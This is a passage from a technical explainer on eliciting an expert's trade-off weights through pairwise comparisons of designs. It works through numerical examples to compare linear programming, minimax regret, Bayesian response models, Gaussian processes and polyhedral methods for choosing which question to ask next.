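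The program resolves the conflict by giving up "A over B", which makes B the best design. It gives up that answer because A and C are further apart than A and B, so the answer about A and C responds more strongly to a change in w. This difference doesn't show which answer was the mistake. If the true w is 0.62 and the expert clicked on the wrong design when comparing A with C, this one slip changes the choice from A to B and lowers utility by 0.034.

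### What a single fitted weight leaves out

When the answers are consistent with each other, every weight vector in the polyhedron gives zero total slack, so the linear program does not distinguish between them. The simplex method, a common type of solver, then returns a corner of the polyhedron. After "A over B" and "A over D", the corners are 4/7 and 2/3. A and B tie at the first corner, and A and D tie at the second, although the expert preferred A in both comparisons. Which corner the solver returns depends on arbitrary details of the software, but it can determine which design is chosen. For example, a design at (0.15, 0.88), which an optimiser might find later, loses to A at the first corner and beats it at the second.

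Lepird suggests minimising the squared slacks to make the solution unique. This can work when answers conflict. For the four answers above, it gives w = 0.546, with a slack of 0.018 on "A over B" and 0.010 on "C over A". For the expert who prefers Q, the total slack is 0.1 at every w between 0.4375 and 0.5625, and squaring selects the midpoint. But squaring can't help when the answers agree, because every w that fits them has zero slack, and so zero squared slack.

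His main objection is that many answers have no effect on the result, because a new answer changes the estimate only if it contradicts the current estimate. In a typical run that he plots, most answers leave the error angle unchanged. "B over C" is a mild case, because it already follows from "A over B". "A over D" is more serious. If the solver has returned w = 4/7 after the first answer, "A over D" rules out 78% of the remaining interval, but the estimate does not move because 4/7 still satisfies it.

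The program's output also doesn't show how uncertain the weights are. It is a single weight vector, whether the expert has answered three questions or three hundred. The total slack measures conflict between answers, not uncertainty in the weights. After one answer it is zero, though w could be anywhere between 4/7 and 1. Lepird notes that the lack of an uncertainty measure makes it hard to tell when the estimate has converged.

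UTA addresses part of this problem with a second stage, which finds the smallest and largest value of each weight for which the total slack stays at or near its minimum. With twelve metrics this takes 24 more linear programs. The solutions are then averaged, which in the example gives (4/7 + 2/3)/2 = 0.619. If the range is wide, the average may be a poor guide.

Engineers often have some idea of the weights before they ask any questions, but linear programming has no natural way to use it. Lepird describes adding a penalty to the objective for moving away from a prior estimate, but someone then has to choose the size of the penalty. Suppose the prior estimate is 0.65 and the program minimises the total slack plus λ × |w − 0.65|. With the same four answers as before, any λ below 0.6 leaves w at 7/13, which selects B. If λ is between 0.6 and 1.3, w is 4/7, where A and B tie, and if λ is above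 1.3, w is 0.65, which selects A. Lepird objects that this returns the designer to the original problem of setting a sensitive number by intuition, and that intuition is even less help with λ than with the weights.

Piecewise-linear functions also cause problems for an optimiser, which, if it works well, will keep finding designs with scores outside the range already observed. Lepird's version of UTASTAR puts the ends of the segments at the scores of observed designs. The lowest alert score in the example is 0.1, so a new design with a score of 0.05 has no defined utility. The team could instead fix the range from 0 to 1 in advance, as the original UTA does. The utility is then defined everywhere, but if there is a separate segment from 0 to 0.1, the answers provide no information about its slope. A weighted sum extends to any score, but it assumes that the exchange rate stays the same outside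 the observed range.

### Keeping every weight that fits

Most of these difficulties come from reducing the polyhedron to one point. One remedy is to choose a more representative point, such as the *analytic centre*, which maximises the product of the margins by which the inequalities hold and so stays well away from every face. Toubia and colleagues used it in market research to estimate what consumers value in a product, according to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020).

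After "A over B" and "A over D", the analytic centre is at w = 0.618, if the calculation includes the requirement that neither weight is negative. Adding "B over C" moves it to 0.627, even though the polyhedron stays the same. Every answer now affects the centre, which meets Lepird's objection, but the size of the shift isn't based on how likely the expert is to be wrong. Repeating a question would also move the centre, even if the team learned nothing from it. If the answers contradict each other, the polyhedron is empty and has no centre.

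Greco and colleagues argue that choosing a single function is either arbitrary or a burden on the expert, who may find it hard to judge the shapes of marginal functions. Their method, called *robust ordinal regression*, compares designs using all the compatible functions. Design x is *necessarily* at least as good as y if every compatible function gives it at least as high a utility, and *possibly* at least as good if at least one does. The first relation holds if the smallest possible value of U(x) − U(y) is zero or more, and the second holds if the largest possible value is zero or more. Each value can be found with a linear program.

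For every w between 4/7 and 2/3, a weighted sum ranks A first and C last. B ranks above D only if w is below 0.6, so their order is undetermined.

These conclusions depend heavily on the weighted sum. Greco and colleagues allow the marginal functions to have any shape, provided that utility never falls as a metric improves. An expert with such a function might give A a utility of 0.55, B 0.30, C 0.70 and D 0.50, perhaps because pilots respond much better to a system that almost never alerts without need. This expert also prefers A to both B and D, but likes C best. Without assuming that the marginal functions are straight lines, we can infer nothing about C from the two answers, so it becomes worth asking whether the expert prefers B to C.

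Robust ordinal regression suits a team choosing from a finite list of designs. It is less useful when searching for new designs, because it can leave two designs unranked, so that an optimiser has no order to follow, and because every new design requires another round of linear programs.

### Minimax regret

The team may have to choose a design before the answers have settled which is best. *Minimax regret* is a rule for this situation. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define it in three steps:

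1. The *pairwise regret* of choosing x instead of y is the largest value of u(y) − u(x) over all utility functions that the answers still allow.
2. The *maximum regret* of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available design.
3. The rule selects the design with the smallest maximum regret.

Maximum regret is therefore the most that the expert could lose if the team chose x and the true utility function were the least favourable one. In the example, the difference between two utilities changes linearly with w, so the team only has to check the ends of the interval. If the expert's only answer so far is "A over B", the worst case for A is w = 1, where D is better than A by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The worst case for D is w = 4/7, where A and B are each better than D by 0.029.

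| Design | No answers, w from 0 to 1 | After "A over B", w from 4/7 to 1 | After "A over D" too, w from 4/7 to 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.100 | **0** |
| B | **0.400** | 0.400 | 0.067 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.167 |
| D | 0.900 | **0.029** | 0.029 |

The table gives the maximum regrets, with the smallest in each column in bold. With no answers, the rule chooses B, the compromise. After one answer, it chooses D, which alerts constantly, although the expert has said nothing about D. After the second, it chooses A, whose maximum regret is zero, so A is best for every remaining w. Regret can also guide the choice of questions.

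Critics of minimax regret consider it too cautious, because it gives full weight to the worst case, however unlikely. It also violates a standard principle of rational choice, because adding a design that the rule does not select can change which of the others it selects. Someone who can put probabilities on the weights might prefer to maximise expected utility. Boutilier and colleagues reply that believable probabilities over utility functions are hard to obtain and to compute with, while bounds are much easier. They add that a good average result is little comfort to a person whose own result is bad, and that clients of automated procurement systems have asked for guarantees about how much money they might be missing out on. Maximum regret provides such a guarantee, and it is also an upper limit on the expected loss, whatever the probabilities are.

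The size of a regret means less when the team relies on pairwise comparisons alone. Comparisons determine only the ratio of the weights, so utilities at different values of w have no common unit. The team can set a unit by making the weights sum to 1 or by fixing the weight on alerts at 1, but this choice can change which option the rule selects. Suppose a further answer had limited w to between 4/7 and 0.75. With weights that sum to 1, the maximum regret is 0.025 for A and 0.029 for D, so the rule selects A. With the weight on alerts fixed at 1, the maximum regret is 0.100 for A and 0.067 for D, so the rule selects D. A regret of zero remains zero under either convention, so the team can safely stop there. In their experiments, Boutilier and colleagues mostly used questions about gambles, which do provide a common unit.

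### Allowing for wrong answers

Each of these methods assumes that every answer is correct. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, warn that one mistake can exclude the true weights and lead to a very poor recommendation. The team might not notice the mistake. Suppose an expert whose true w is 0.62 mistakenly answers "C over A" to the first question, which puts w below 7/13. The expert then correctly answers "B over C", which puts w above 1/2. B is the best design at every remaining w, so its maximum regret is zero and the team stops. It never asks the expert to compare A and B, because the first answer already seems to imply that B is better. At the true w, A is better than B by 0.034, so the guarantee of zero regret is false.

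Vayanos and colleagues address this for decisions where a bad recommendation would have serious consequences. Their main case is a homeless services agency choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing. Each answer k may have an error εₖ ≥ 0, so "x over y" requires only p·(x − y) > −εₖ. The team sets a limit Γ on the total error beforehand, and the polyhedron contains every weight vector that fits the answers within that limit. The team then uses this polyhedron to choose by minimax regret or by the highest worst-case utility.

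To set the budget, they suggest treating the expert's judgement of each design as subject to random shocks. If the shocks are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the expert answers K questions, the budget for a probability p is

Γ = 2σ√K × erf⁻¹(2p − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. With four answers, σ = 0.01 and p = 0.95, Γ is about 0.047. For the four answers that contain the cycle, this allows any w between 0.505 and 0.574. B has a maximum regret of only 0.002 on that interval, compared with 0.047 for A, so the team would choose B. A budget below 0.023 would leave no weights at all, which would tell the team that the expert is less consistent than it had assumed.

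An earlier method by Bertsimas and O'Hair limits the number of wrong answers instead of the total size of the errors. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too permissive, because it lets an expert be wrong even about two designs that are far apart in utility. They instead assume that errors occur when the expert only slightly prefers one design to the other. That assumption is reasonable for close judgements but not for slips. If the true w is 0.62 and "C over A" was a wrong click, that answer alone requires a slack of 0.106, which is more than twice the budget, so the true weight is excluded.

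Escamocher and colleagues also count mistakes. They draw a large random sample of weight vectors, count how many of the expert's answers each one contradicts, and keep the vectors within k mistakes of the lowest count. They want to avoid the computing time of Bayesian methods and the need to specify a prior. For the four answers with the cycle, the counts are as follows.

| w | Answers contradicted | Number | Best design |
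|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | A over B, B over C | 2 | C |
| 1/2 to 7/13 | A over B | 1 | B |
| 7/13 to 4/7 | A over B, C over A | 2 | B |
| 4/7 to 2/3 | C over A | 1 | A |
| Above 2/3 | A over D, C over A | 2 | D |

With k = 0, the method keeps two separate intervals of weights. Weights in the first favour B and make "A over B" the mistaken answer, while weights in the second favour A and make "C over A" the mistaken answer. The second interval contains the true weight of 0.62. With k = 1, the method keeps every weight, because four answers are too few to rule any out when k is that high.

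The team would need more answers to choose between the two intervals. Escamocher and colleagues assume that the expert gets each question wrong with the same probability ρ, independently of the others. Suppose ρ is 0.1, and the team asks ten more questions that experts with w = 0.62 and w = 0.52 would answer differently. If the true weight is 0.62, those questions should on average add eight more mistakes to the count for 0.52 than to the count for 0.62, with a standard deviation of 1.9. That would be more than enough to separate the two weights, unless the expert's mistakes have a common cause, such as misreading the scale for alerts.

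## Estimating the weights by Bayesian inference

Counting contradictions can leave two separate intervals of w, with no reason to favour either. *Bayesian inference* instead assigns a probability to every possible weight, and each answer raises or lowers these probabilities.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The team starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights that describes its beliefs before it asks any questions. It also needs a *response model*, a formula for the probability of each answer given the expert's weights. Once the expert has answered, the formula shows how probable those answers would have been under each possible weight vector. This probability is the *likelihood*. Bayes' rule combines the two:

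posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × likelihood(w)

The *posterior* describes the team's beliefs after seeing the answers. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the team divides each product by the sum of all the products to get probabilities that add up to 1.

Suppose the team considers only three values of w, namely 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and thinks them equally probable. It uses a logistic response model with a slope of 10:

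P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × [u(x) − u(y)]))

Under this formula, the expert picks the better design with probability 0.73 if the utilities differ by 0.1, and 0.95 if they differ by 0.3.

At w = 0.5, A's utility is 0.05 below B's, so the answer "A over B" has probability 0.378. The probability is 0.550 at w = 0.6 and 0.711 at w = 0.7. Dividing each probability by the sum of all three gives the posterior after one answer. The table continues with the other three answers from the linear programming example, including "C over A", which contradicts the first.

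| Latest answer | Probability of w = 0.5 | of w = 0.6 | of w = 0.7 | Posterior mean of w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| A over B | 0.230 | 0.336 | 0.434 | 0.620 |
| B over C | 0.173 | 0.326 | 0.501 | 0.633 |
| A over D | 0.205 | 0.341 | 0.454 | 0.625 |
| C over A | 0.452 | 0.374 | 0.175 | 0.572 |

"B over C" did not change the linear program's result because it already follows from "A over B". In Bayesian inference, it raises the mean of w from 0.620 to 0.633, because "A over B" might have been a mistake and an expert with a w of 0.5, who finds B and C equally good, would choose B only half the time. "C over A" then lowers the mean to 0.572, but more than half of the probability stays on 0.6 and 0.7, the values at which "C over A" was the mistake.

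Because utility is linear in w, the expected utility of a design is its utility at the posterior mean. At that mean, 0.572, A and B are the two best designs and differ by less than 0.001, whereas the linear program selected B. The average again depends on the unit of utility. If the team fixes the weight on alerts at 1 instead of making the weights sum to 1, the average weight on risk is 1.42. This corresponds to w = 0.587, where A is clearly ahead.

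With only four answers, the result still depends considerably on the prior and the slope. With a flat prior from 0 to 1, the posterior mean is 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and B is the best choice. With the original three values and a slope of 100, which describes a much more careful expert, w = 0.5 has a posterior probability of 93%. A careful expert is unlikely to make a large mistake, and preferring C to A loses 0.08 in utility at w = 0.6, while preferring A to B loses only 0.05 at w = 0.5.

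### Noise in the utilities

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested that people perceive the value of each option with a random error. If the errors for two designs are independent and normal, each with standard deviation σ, their difference has standard deviation √2σ. This gives

P(x over y) = Φ( [u(x) − u(y)] / (√2σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

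The logistic formula is the *Bradley-Terry* model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. With a slope of 10, its probabilities stay within about 0.01 of those from Thurstone's formula with σ = 0.12. The relative difference is larger for blunders. An expert with a w of 1 should find A better than C by 0.6. This expert has a 1 in 400 chance of choosing C under the logistic model and about a 1 in 5,000 chance under Thurstone's. A careless click therefore counts more heavily against the true weights under Thurstone's model.

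In both models, doubling every weight has the same effect as halving the noise. The team can either make the weights sum to 1 and choose a slope, or fix the slope and let the length of the weight vector vary, in which case a longer vector means a more consistent expert.

### Noise in the weights

Lepird models the noise as variation in the weights. He assumes that for each answer the expert draws a new weight vector p from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and applies it without error. The team must estimate μ.

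To derive the likelihood, turn every metric so that higher is better and write d = x − y. The expert prefers x if p·d > 0. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is also normal, so p·d has a normal distribution with mean μ·d and variance dᵀΣd. The probability that it is above zero is

P(x over y) = Φ( μ·d / √(dᵀΣd) )

Lepird assumes that the draws are independent, so the likelihood of all the strict answers is the product of these probabilities.

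For "A over B", d is (0.3, −0.4). If μ is (0.7, 0.3) and both weights have a variance of 0.1, then p·d has mean μ·d = 0.09 and variance 0.1 × (0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.025. Its standard deviation is 0.158, so the expert prefers A with probability Φ(0.57) = 0.715.

The formula in Lepird's thesis divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which would give Φ(3.6), or 0.9998. This can't be right. If both differences shrink to a hundredth of their size, the sign of p·d stays the same for every p, so the probability should not change. The printed formula instead gives Φ(360), a higher probability even though the designs are more alike. Lepird's R package, prefeR, has the correct version, where the code in *R/likelihood.R* (2022) takes the square root of the variance.

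The package also gives every weight the same variance and no correlation with the others. The documentation for prefeR's *BayesPrefClass* calls this variance the "confusion factor" and sets it to 0.1 by default. If Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, the formula simplifies to

P(x over y) = Φ( |μ| cos θ / σ )

where θ is the angle between μ and d. The length of d has dropped out, so the reliability of an answer depends only on the direction in which the two designs differ. The next table compares the three models for an expert with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The second row pairs B with a near-copy that differs from it in the same direction as A, but by a hundredth as much. The third pairs B with the design at (0.6, 0.5), which is worse on both metrics.

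| Better design over worse | Difference in utility | Thurstone, σ = 0.12 | Bradley-Terry, slope 10 | Lepird, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.09 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.715 |
| (0.497, 0.404) over B | 0.0009 | 0.502 | 0.502 | 0.715 |
| B over (0.6, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.722 | 0.731 | 0.987 |

Lepird's model looks wrong in the second row, since few people could reliably tell apart designs that differ by less than half a percentage point on each metric. It is more believable than the Bradley-Terry model in the third row. An expert who sees that B is better on both metrics has no trade-off to make, yet the Bradley-Terry model gives a 27% chance of choosing the worse design.

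A team could combine the two kinds of noise by adding Thurstone's variance under the square root. With an error of 0.01 on each utility, the three probabilities become 0.715, 0.525 and 0.983, which are all reasonable.

### Answers of "indifferent"

The simplest way to allow for indifference is to set a threshold, ε, on the difference in utility. In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Guo and Sanner (2010) interpret "indifferent" as a difference of at most ε and a strict preference as a larger one. Exactly one of the three answers then applies to each pair, so their probabilities sum to 1. With ε = 0.02 and no other noise, an expert who is indifferent between A and B has a w between 0.543 and 0.6.

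Guo and Sanner instead extended the Bradley-Terry model for their simulated users. The user says "indifferent" with probability exp(−β × |u(x) − u(y)|) and otherwise chooses by the logistic formula. With β = 10 and w = 0.6, this user would be indifferent between A and B 82% of the time.

Lepird uses a band whose width depends on the pair. With the standard deviation in place of the variance, his formula is

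P(indifferent) = Φ(z + 0.5) − Φ(z − 0.5), where z = μ·d / √(dᵀΣd)

This is highest, at 0.383, when the two designs have the same utility under μ. But he does not reduce the probabilities of the two strict answers to compensate, so the three sum to more than 1. The estimate can still be sensible, because multiplying a likelihood by a constant doesn't affect the posterior, but the excess is not constant. A team that wants to predict how often the expert will give each answer has to correct it.

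prefeR fixes the band at 0.5 units of utility on either side of zero, so its effect depends on the scale of the metrics. With scores from 0 to 1, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the default variance, the package gives "indifferent" a probability of 0.998 for A and B. The team would learn almost nothing from this answer, because it is nearly as probable under most other weights. If the engineers record the same scores from 0 to 100 and leave the weights and variance unchanged, the probability falls to 0.025. They should therefore choose a scale that suits the band, or change the band in the code.

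### Choosing a prior

Engineers usually know the sign of each weight and have a rough idea of its size. Lepird recommends an *exponential* prior in this case, with density λ exp(−λμᵢ) for positive μᵢ and zero for negative μᵢ. Its mean is 1/λ. It has the highest entropy of all distributions over positive numbers with that mean, so it assumes as little as possible beyond what the engineers know.

Knowing the sign of the weights is useful because a prior that excludes negative weights can prevent absurd conclusions. For example, the answers "A over B" and "C over A" contradict each other if both weights must be positive. Without that restriction, weights of −1.25 and −1 satisfy both answers, which would mean that the expert wants more collisions and more needless alerts.

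A flat prior over weight vectors of any length fails when the strict answers are consistent. Doubling μ then makes all of them more probable, however large μ already is, so the posterior has no peak. Its total probability is also infinite, so it has no mean. The team can avoid this by fixing the length of the vector or by using an exponential or normal prior, which makes very large weights improbable.

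The prior also replaces the linear program's penalty for departing from a prior estimate, because the prior and the response model together determine how much the answers count. The team still has to choose the spread of the prior and the amount of noise, but it can base these choices on how unsure it is and how often the expert errs. Lepird found that his results were not very sensitive to the variance σ². This is expected from the formula, because changing σ only rescales μ, apart from the effect of the prior.

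### Finding the most probable weights

Earlier methods updated the distribution after each answer and used the result as the prior for the next. This is correct in principle, but a normal prior is no longer normal after one answer, so these methods had to approximate it each time. Lepird keeps all the answers and recomputes the posterior from the original prior whenever a new one arrives. With a few dozen answers, this takes very little computing time.

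The quickest summary of the posterior is its highest point, the *MAP estimate*, short for maximum a posteriori. An optimiser can find it by starting anywhere and climbing, provided that there are no lower peaks where it could get stuck. Lepird proves that there are none if Σ is fixed and the prior is *log-concave*, which means that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. The proof has three steps:

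1. The logarithm of Φ(z) is concave, and z = μ·d / √(dᵀΣd) is linear in μ, so each strict answer contributes a concave function of μ to the log-likelihood.
2. Φ(z + 0.5) − Φ(z − 0.5) is the area under a normal curve over an interval of fixed width. Its logarithm is also concave in z, so the same holds for answers of "indifferent".
3. The log-posterior is the sum of these functions and the log-prior, apart from a constant, and a sum of concave functions is concave.

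The misprinted variance does not affect the proof, because for a fixed Σ both versions divide μ·d by a constant.

If the prior is *strictly* log-concave, like the normal distribution, the posterior has at most one maximum. Lepird also counts the exponential distribution as strictly log-concave, but its logarithm is a straight line, so several sets of weights can tie for the maximum. Suppose both weights have an exponential prior with mean 1, and the expert's only answer is that B is better than the design at (0.6, 0.5). The posterior then depends only on the sum of the two weights, so all pairs whose sum maximizes it are tied. Such ties disappear once the expert has compared designs that differ in enough independent directions, which takes at least twelve answers when there are twelve metrics.

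The exponential prior can also push the MAP estimate of a weight to exactly zero, because its logarithm subtracts an amount proportional to each weight. After "A over B" alone, with the same prior and the default variance, the MAP estimate is about 0.25 for risk and 0 for alerts. An optimiser that used these weights would ignore needless alerts. The posterior mean is about 1.5 for risk and 0.5 for alerts, so alerts keep roughly a quarter of the total weight. The mean is therefore the safer estimate when there are few answers and the prior is exponential.

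### Sampling from the posterior

To find the mean, the team needs the whole posterior, not just its peak. With twelve weights, a grid of values would be far too large. The *Metropolis algorithm* draws a sample instead:

1. Start at some weight vector.
2. Propose a random step to a nearby vector.
3. If the posterior is higher there, take the step. If it is lower, take the step with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. Otherwise, stay.
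4. Record the current position and repeat.

After the four answers in the example, the algorithm would accept a proposed step from w = 0.5 to 0.6 with probability 0.374/0.452 = 0.83, and a step from 0.6 to 0.7 with probability 0.47. Over a long run, it visits each weight in proportion to its posterior probability. Because it uses only ratios, it doesn't have to compute the total that Bayes' rule divides by. Lepird reports that it worked well with up to twelve weights.

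The sample also measures uncertainty, which the linear program did not. The team can see how widely the weights vary and how often each design is best. In the example, design A is best only at w = 0.6, which has a probability of 0.37. It still has the highest expected utility, by a narrow margin, because it is never far behind the best design.

These computations are fast because the likelihood of a linear utility function has a simple formula. The formula, like linear programming, also works for functions that are linear in the unknown coefficients but not in the metrics. But if the function has an unknown exponent for each metric, the weight vectors that agree with an answer no longer fill one side of a flat boundary, so Φ does not give their probability.

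Lepird then estimates the probability of each answer by drawing many weight vectors around μ and counting how many lead to the expert's answer. With 1,000 draws, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.014, so the likelihood is noisy as well as slow to compute. He uses a *pseudo-marginal* version of the Metropolis algorithm, which can draw valid samples despite the noise but explores the posterior more slowly. Generating 1,000 samples for three parameters and 20 answers took about 20 seconds on a four-core computer in 2015. Lepird considers that too slow for an internet radio station choosing the next song, but tolerable in engineering. It would add little to the 20 minutes that an ACAS X team waits for each simulation.

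### Faster approximate updates

Guo and Sanner wanted a method for online shops, where a delay of more than a few seconds would put users off. They divide each attribute into levels, give each level its own weight, and describe their beliefs about the weights by a normal distribution. The method has to store only a mean and a variance for each weight. After every answer, they replace the exact posterior with the normal distribution that has the same means and variances. They adapted this technique, called *moment matching*, from TrueSkill, a system for rating players.

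A one-dimensional example shows the error that the approximation introduces. Suppose the prior for w is normal with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and the expert makes no mistakes. The answer "A over B" rules out all values of w below 4/7. The remaining distribution has a mean of 0.663 and a standard deviation of 0.066, but a normal distribution with those values puts 8% of its probability back below 4/7. If the next answer is "A over D", the estimate becomes 0.613, but if the two answers arrive in the opposite order, the final estimate is 0.625. The exact posterior mean is 0.618 in either order.

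*Expectation propagation* reduces this dependence on order by repeatedly revising the approximation for each answer until the results converge. Lepird calls Guo and Sanner's method expectation propagation, but they process each answer only once and call their procedure *assumed density filtering*, the usual name for the one-pass version.

Both versions still make the other simplification, treating the weights as uncorrelated. Comparisons determine the ratios between weights, so if the weight on risk is higher than expected, the weight on alerts is probably higher too. A distribution without correlations can't represent this, and it can leave both weights uncertain even when the answers have determined their ratio quite precisely. Lepird rejected the approximation for engineering design because his users can wait a few more seconds for a more accurate result.

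### Utilities without a formula

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, do without weights altogether. They treat the utility of each design as an unknown number, and assume that similar designs have similar utilities. Their prior is a *Gaussian process*, which gives the utilities of any set of designs a joint normal distribution. A simple choice for the covariance between the utilities of x and y is

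K(x, y) = exp( −(κ/2) × |x − y|² )

where κ controls how quickly the similarity fades with distance. With κ = 4, the utilities of A and D have a correlation of 0.90, and those of C and D only 0.07. For the answers, Chu and Ghahramani use Thurstone's formula.

This approach can represent preferences that a weighted sum cannot, such as a preference for Q or a trade-off that depends on the number of reversals. Chu and Ghahramani also prove that finding the MAP estimate is a convex problem, using the concavity of log Φ as Lepird did ten years later. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of designs compared, which is not a problem for a hundred designs, and extra answers about the same designs add little time. The team can set κ and the noise level to the values that make the observed answers most probable.

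The exact posterior again has no convenient form. Chu and Ghahramani use the *Laplace approximation*, a normal distribution centred on the MAP estimate, with its spread set by the curvature of the log posterior there. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) describes expectation propagation as more accurate than the Laplace approximation but slower in practice.

Both approximations can be inaccurate because the true posterior is lopsided. Suppose the difference between two utilities has a standard normal prior, and an expert who never makes mistakes prefers the first design. The posterior is the positive half of the normal curve, with its peak at 0 and its mean at 0.80, so an approximation centred on the peak underestimates the mean. *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes* (2020) gives a seven-comparison example in which the Laplace approximation heavily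 underestimates the mean at one point. In *A unified framework for closed-form nonparametric regression, classification, preference and mixed problems* (2020), a test with 45 comparisons among 25 points shows clear errors in both approximations. Sampling avoids the problem, and *DT-PBO* (2025) lists it as an alternative to both, though it takes more computation.

Gaussian processes also need more answers than a weighted sum, because comparing two designs reveals little about designs very different from both. In *Gaussian Process Preference Elicitation*, Bonilla, Guo and Sanner reduce the number of answers needed from each new person by learning a shared prior from people who have already answered. This could help a team that consults several aviation experts with similar preferences.

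For an optimiser, the more serious weakness is that this prior does not include the fact that fewer collisions and fewer alerts are better. Suppose the expert has given one answer, "B over C", and κ is 4. A perfect design, with no collisions and no needless alerts, lies far from both B and C, so its estimated utility stays close to the prior mean of zero and is only 56% of B's. An optimiser would therefore choose B over the perfect design. The team would have to add the preference for fewer collisions and alerts as a constraint, whereas a weighted sum includes it if the weights are positive.

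## Choosing the next pair to show

Whether the team fits the answers by linear programming or by Bayesian inference, it has to decide which pair to show next.

### One weight and a reliable expert

With two metrics, the only unknown is w. If one design has Δr less risk and Δa more alerts than the other, the expert is indifferent between them at

w = Δa / (Δr + Δa)

We call this value the pair's *tie point*. The expert's answer shows whether w is above or below it. If the expert never makes mistakes, the team can use *binary search*. At each step, it shows a pair whose tie point is in the middle of the remaining interval, then keeps the half that agrees with the answer.

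Suppose the true w is 0.62. B and C tie at w = 0.5, and the expert prefers B, so w is between 0.5 and 1. The next pair should tie at the midpoint, 0.75. No two of the four designs tie there, but D does with an imaginary design at (0.2, 0.7), a slightly quieter version of A. The expert prefers the imaginary design, so w is below 0.75. Four more questions, with tie points at 0.625, 0.5625, 0.594 and 0.609, narrow the interval to between 0.609 and 0.625.

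Since each question halves the interval, reducing it from length 1 to length ε takes log₂(1/ε) questions, rounded up. The team needs six questions to know w to within 0.01 in either direction, which is an interval of length 0.02, and nine to know it to within 0.001.

Hiranandani and colleagues used this idea for *metric elicitation*, which finds how an expert weighs the two kinds of error a classifier can make. For example, a medical classifier might estimate the probability that a patient is ill and raise an alarm if that probability exceeds a threshold. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) explains that each pair of weights on false alarms and missed cases has exactly one best threshold. Finding the expert's favourite threshold therefore reveals the weights.

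Here the expert compares classifiers that lie on the front, instead of pairs built to tie at the midpoint, so they judge only trade-offs that a classifier could offer. The expert's utility rises along the front to a single peak and then falls, so a comparison shows only that the peak isn't beyond the worse of the two. Halving the interval therefore takes more than one question. In a study with human subjects, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) needed at most three questions per round and stopped when the interval was no longer than 0.05. From a starting length of 1, that would take five rounds and up to fifteen questions.

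*Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2018) shows that no comparison-based method can improve on this logarithmic growth in the worst case. It also shows that binary search tolerates some mistakes. If the expert errs only when two classifiers are almost equally good, the search may choose the wrong half of the range near the true value, but the final error stays within a limit that depends on how close in quality two classifiers must be for the expert to err.

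An early mistake does more damage. If the expert with w = 0.62 accidentally picks C over B, the search permanently rules out values above 0.5. Every later answer pushes the estimate up towards 0.5, where it stays.

### Several weights

With more metrics, the natural extension of binary search is to cut the polyhedron of remaining weights through its centre, so that either answer removes roughly half the volume. However, the volume can become small while some weights remain uncertain. Suppose two weights are unknown and their possible values fill a square with sides of length 1. Ten questions that all halve the square in the same direction leave a strip less than 0.001 wide but still 1 long, so the team knows one weight almost exactly but has learned nothing about the other.

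Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, addressed this in 2004 by cutting across the polyhedron's longest dimension:

1. Find the analytic centre and an ellipsoid around the polyhedron that approximates its shape.
2. Find the two points where the ellipsoid's longest axis meets the boundary of the polyhedron. These are two very different weight vectors that both fit every answer so far.
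3. For each of the two vectors, find the feasible design with the highest utility, subject to a common limit on the design's utility at the centre.
4. Show the expert these two designs.

If both designs reach the limit, an expert whose weights are at the centre is indifferent between them, so the cut passes through the centre. Toubia and his co-authors call this property *choice balance*. They tried the method on the design of executive education programmes, with 354 web respondents who chose among four programmes at a time.

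The original polyhedral method treats every answer as certain, so one mistake distorts every later question. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) acknowledge in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* that the method had improved accuracy when people made few errors but not when they made many. They added a model of response errors and, optionally, an informative prior.

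A mathematical gap remained even for perfect answers. The designs in step 3 come from an optimisation over feasible designs, so the cut may not be perpendicular to the longest axis, and two successive cuts may be nearly parallel. Nobody had proved how fast the polyhedron shrinks. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, from June 2026, closes the gap by choosing the cuts first and the designs afterwards. For n metrics, each round has four steps:

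1. Find the smallest ball that contains the polyhedron.
2. Choose n − 1 planes through the centre of the ball, all perpendicular to one another.
3. For each plane, construct a pair of designs between which any expert with weights on that plane would be indifferent, and ask about it.
4. Keep the part of the polyhedron that agrees with all the answers. Stop if the new ball is small enough.

The proof assumes that the expert makes no errors and has a linear utility function, and that the initial polyhedron is bounded and contains the true weights. Under these assumptions, with three or more metrics, each round multiplies the radius of the ball by at most √((n − 2)/(n − 1)). The guarantee weakens quickly as n grows. The table shows how many questions the team needs to be sure that the error is at most a tenth of the first ball's diameter.

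| Metrics | Questions per round | Largest possible factor per round | Questions that guarantee the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.707 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.816 | 36 |
| 12 | 11 | 0.953 | 539 |

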